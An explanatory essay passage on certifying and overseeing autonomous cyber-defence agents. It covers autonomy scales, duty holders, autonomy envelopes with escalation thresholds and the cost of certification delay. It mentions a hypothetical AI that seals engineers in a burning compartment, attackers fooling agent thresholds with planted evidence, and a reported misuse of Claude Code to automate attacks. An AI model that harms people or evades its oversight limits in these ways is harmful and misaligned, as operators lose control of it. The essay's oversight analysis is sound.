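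In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued further guidance on adopting AI agents securely. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI and the future of cybersecurity*, they warned that agents become more dangerous when connected to sensitive infrastructure, outside tools and internal permissions. A defence agent needs at least the connections to sensitive infrastructure and internal permissions to do its job.

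The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Digital Watch reports that the work focuses on verifying agents' identities, so that organisations know which agents to trust, what each may do and how to trace its actions. Such standards could help the factory's mode controller reject commands from an impostor or an unapproved version of the agent. They would not ensure that the approved version makes good decisions, so it could still isolate the wrong server.

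### A third judgement for systems that operate themselves

Existing military procedures assess machines and their users separately. In *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, a paper for a 2024 naval engineering conference, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues argue that autonomous systems need an additional judgement. Peter Spayne is a Royal Navy weapon engineer, and his co-authors work at Cranfield University.

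British forces currently judge both equipment and the people who operate it. Equipment is *safe to operate* when its safety case satisfies the relevant authority, which for naval equipment is the Naval Authority. People *operate safely* when they have suitable training and follow the rules. Spayne and colleagues compare these judgements to a car's roadworthiness certificate and its driver's licence.

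An AI system that makes its own decisions fits neither judgement well. The authorities that train sailors lack the expertise to examine a model's training data, and the usual equipment checks handle unpredictable decisions poorly. Spayne and colleagues therefore propose a third judgement, that the system is *safe to operate itself safely*. It would supplement the other two, since the system still has ordinary hardware and people may need to take over.

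Their example of a shipboard fire closely resembles containment. An ordinary automated system follows a fixed table, so heat and smoke together trigger an alarm and a spray. In their hypothetical autonomous version, an AI system also considers a fuel leak, the crew's position and enemy activity. It seals the burning compartment with engineers inside, killing them to save the ship. The choice might prevent a greater disaster, but nobody could have predicted it from a table, and someone might have to defend it in court.

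Spayne and colleagues want people to be able to adjust the degree of autonomy like a volume control. Their scale starts with manual and remote control. At degree 1, the system assists an operator. At degree 2, it responds to its surroundings in a limited way, as adaptive cruise control does. At degree 3, it acts independently within a defined environment, and at degree 4, it does so in a much less restricted one. A person can still override it at both of these degrees. Degree 5 has no override, and Spayne and colleagues consider it impossible with current technology.

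A *duty holder* is a named person who is responsible for a risk to life and must keep it as low as reasonably practicable. Their seniority determines how serious a risk they may accept. A ship's commanding officer can accept minor risks, while bigger ones go to more senior duty holders. The structure dates from Haddon-Cave's review of the Nimrod loss. Naming the person responsible makes it harder for everyone to assume that somebody else has checked the argument.

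A new system would receive only interim accreditation. It could gain full accreditation after a long record of safe use, and the authority could withdraw either at any time. Before development began, the team would have to show that the task needed autonomy. Spayne and colleagues expect that some systems will never pass, and consider buying autonomous systems by default unviable for now.

The proposal is still hypothetical. It comes from a literature review and 20 interviews, mostly about naval equipment and weapons, and the researchers were still testing it through further interviews when they published. It lacks numerical criteria for the third judgement. It is mainly useful for showing that the present system could approve both the machine and its operators without anyone examining the machine's decisions.

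### The three judgements at the factory

The factory agent's Contain mode fits degree 3 because it acts within a defined environment and staff can override it. Its Recommend mode is closer to degree 1. The factory's owner could divide the three judgements as follows.

| Judgement | What it covers | Main evidence | Who could judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe to operate | The mode controller, network verifier and rollback | Tests and proofs that hold whatever the agent proposes | An independent assessor |
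| Operate safely | The staff who supervise the agent and take over from it | Unannounced drills | The owner, with outside testers |
| Safe to operate itself safely | The agent's choices within its limits | Hidden tests, attacks by professionals and a record of use | An assessor with expertise in learned systems |

The first judgement can remove much of what the third would otherwise have to establish. If the mode controller reliably stops the agent from isolating the operational server, the third judgement does not need to establish that the agent would never choose to. It must still cover the choices the controller allows, such as isolating three healthy user machines during a busy shift.

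The duty holder should be someone responsible for both production and security. A security manager gets credit when the agent stops an attack but may not be held responsible for a day's lost output. A shift manager could accept the risk of isolating user machines, but only the site director could allow the agent to isolate the operational server without approval.

Interim accreditation would limit the consequences of early mistakes, but one factory's record could not show that the failure rate is very low. By the 3/n rule, 180 days without an interruption supports an upper limit of one interruption per 60 days, far above the safety case's target.

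A central authority that certified the same agent at many sites could collect evidence much faster than individual owners, who seldom see each other's failures. In 300 days, a hundred factories would produce the 30,000 days of experience that the safety case requires. They would all have to run the same version of the agent on similar networks, and their experience would still provide little evidence about a new attack that affected them all at once.

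### Who should make the decision?

Independent certification before deployment is most useful where owners cannot examine an agent themselves. A supplier can show its methods to an assessor while keeping them secret from customers. The assessor can also hire skilled attackers, which few small companies could afford, and keep some tests hidden from the developer. QinetiQ's work for the British military shows that outside evaluation is practical, although the agents involved received no certificate.

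An outside certifier cannot know every network, however. It could establish that a mode controller enforces its limits, but those limits also have to protect the right machines. If nobody tells the certifier that production depends on the password server, a certified agent could still stop the factory. The owner also has to keep the network within the operating context the certificate covers after certification.

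The advantage of leaving the whole decision to the owner is that the owner knows how much harm an interruption would do and can adjust the agent's limits or withdraw permission immediately. But many owners lack the necessary expertise. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* points out that regional utilities and healthcare organisations already struggle to keep up with good security practice. Owners' mistakes also affect people who had no part in the decision, such as patients and households that lose their water supply.

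Yazdinejad and colleagues propose a different arrangement in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a July 2026 policy paper from the Balsillie School of International Affairs in Canada. They start from what they call the "governance latency gap". An electricity grid may need to isolate a substation within milliseconds, but approval procedures take minutes or longer. People must therefore make the important decisions when they design the system.

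The owner would write an *autonomy envelope*, which lists what the agent may do without approval, what it must never change, how long it may act and what happens if it fails. This is close to a bounded mode. *Escalation thresholds* would then determine when the agent has to involve a person:

escalate if t > T, or confidence < τ_C, or risk > τ_R, or externality > τ_X

Here t is most naturally read as the time the agent has acted without a person's renewal, and T is the limit on that time. Risk measures possible disruption, and externality measures the effect on other organisations. If any value crosses its threshold, the agent must ask for authorisation or move to a mode with less authority.

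The externality threshold would fill a gap in the factory's safety case. If the agent blocked a range of addresses used by a supplier's ordering system, production might continue for a week on existing stock, so the change would not immediately violate any of the factory's rules. But the supplier would lose business at once. The threshold would make the agent ask before causing another company such a loss.

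Yazdinejad and colleagues also want outside auditors to be able to reconstruct every decision from protected logs, including the versions of the model and rules in use. This would make it easier to assign responsibility and improve the thresholds. But an audit after an outage cannot replace testing beforehand, and the paper does not name an authority to approve the envelope or suggest values for the thresholds. Attackers could also exploit the thresholds by planting convincing false evidence to keep the agent's confidence high, or by making an attack confusing enough to force the agent to stop and wait for a person.

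An independent body could certify the parts that enforce the agent's limits, while the owner sets those limits for each network. The more harm the agent's permitted actions could cause, the more outside testing its judgement would need. For a few user machines, the owner might reasonably accept good test results from the supplier. For a hospital or water company, the people who would be harmed have a strong claim to an independent decision.

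### The cost of delay

Attackers do not need to certify their agents. In late 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 targets and automated 80% to 90% of the operation, according to Just Security. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) points out that one person can launch automated attacks with little infrastructure, while defenders have to integrate, test and coordinate their systems. It warns that organisations must choose between using agents they cannot properly oversee and accepting delays that their adversaries do not face.

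Dotterrer and colleagues at the US Army Cyber Institute also describe a circular problem. Organisations hesitate to use agents they do not trust, but without experience of real use, regulators may write rules that are too strict or too lenient. American policy favours faster adoption, and the national cyber strategy of March 2026 promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for defending and disrupting networks.

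The cost of waiting can be compared with the benefit of certification. Let V be the net benefit per month of using the uncertified agent, after subtracting the harm it causes. Let D be the delay in months, S the monthly reduction in harm that certification brings, and M the number of months the certificate remains valid. Leaving aside the cost of the assessment, waiting is worthwhile if

S × M > V × D

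Suppose that the agent would save the factory £20,000 a month, certification takes nine months, and the resulting improvements save another £4,000 a month. The delay costs £180,000, so the certificate must remain valid for more than 45 months to recover that loss. A mode controller that stays the same for years might reach that point, but an agent that its developer retrains every few months never would.

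The owner can also reduce the cost of delay by running the agent in Recommend during the assessment. If this provides three-quarters of the benefit, the delay costs only £45,000, and the certificate has to last just over 11 months. These figures are invented and ignore rare disasters, which could justify a much longer wait. If the uncertified agent does more harm than good, V is negative and waiting costs nothing.

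No law currently requires these agents to be certified, so certification is not holding them back. Microsoft's containment software already runs on customers' networks. Dotterrer and colleagues find that more ambitious defence agents face basic technical barriers, including the gap between simulators and real networks and the difficulty of adding new machines or actions. Removing a future certification requirement would not solve those problems, though a slow certification process could delay agents that overcome them.
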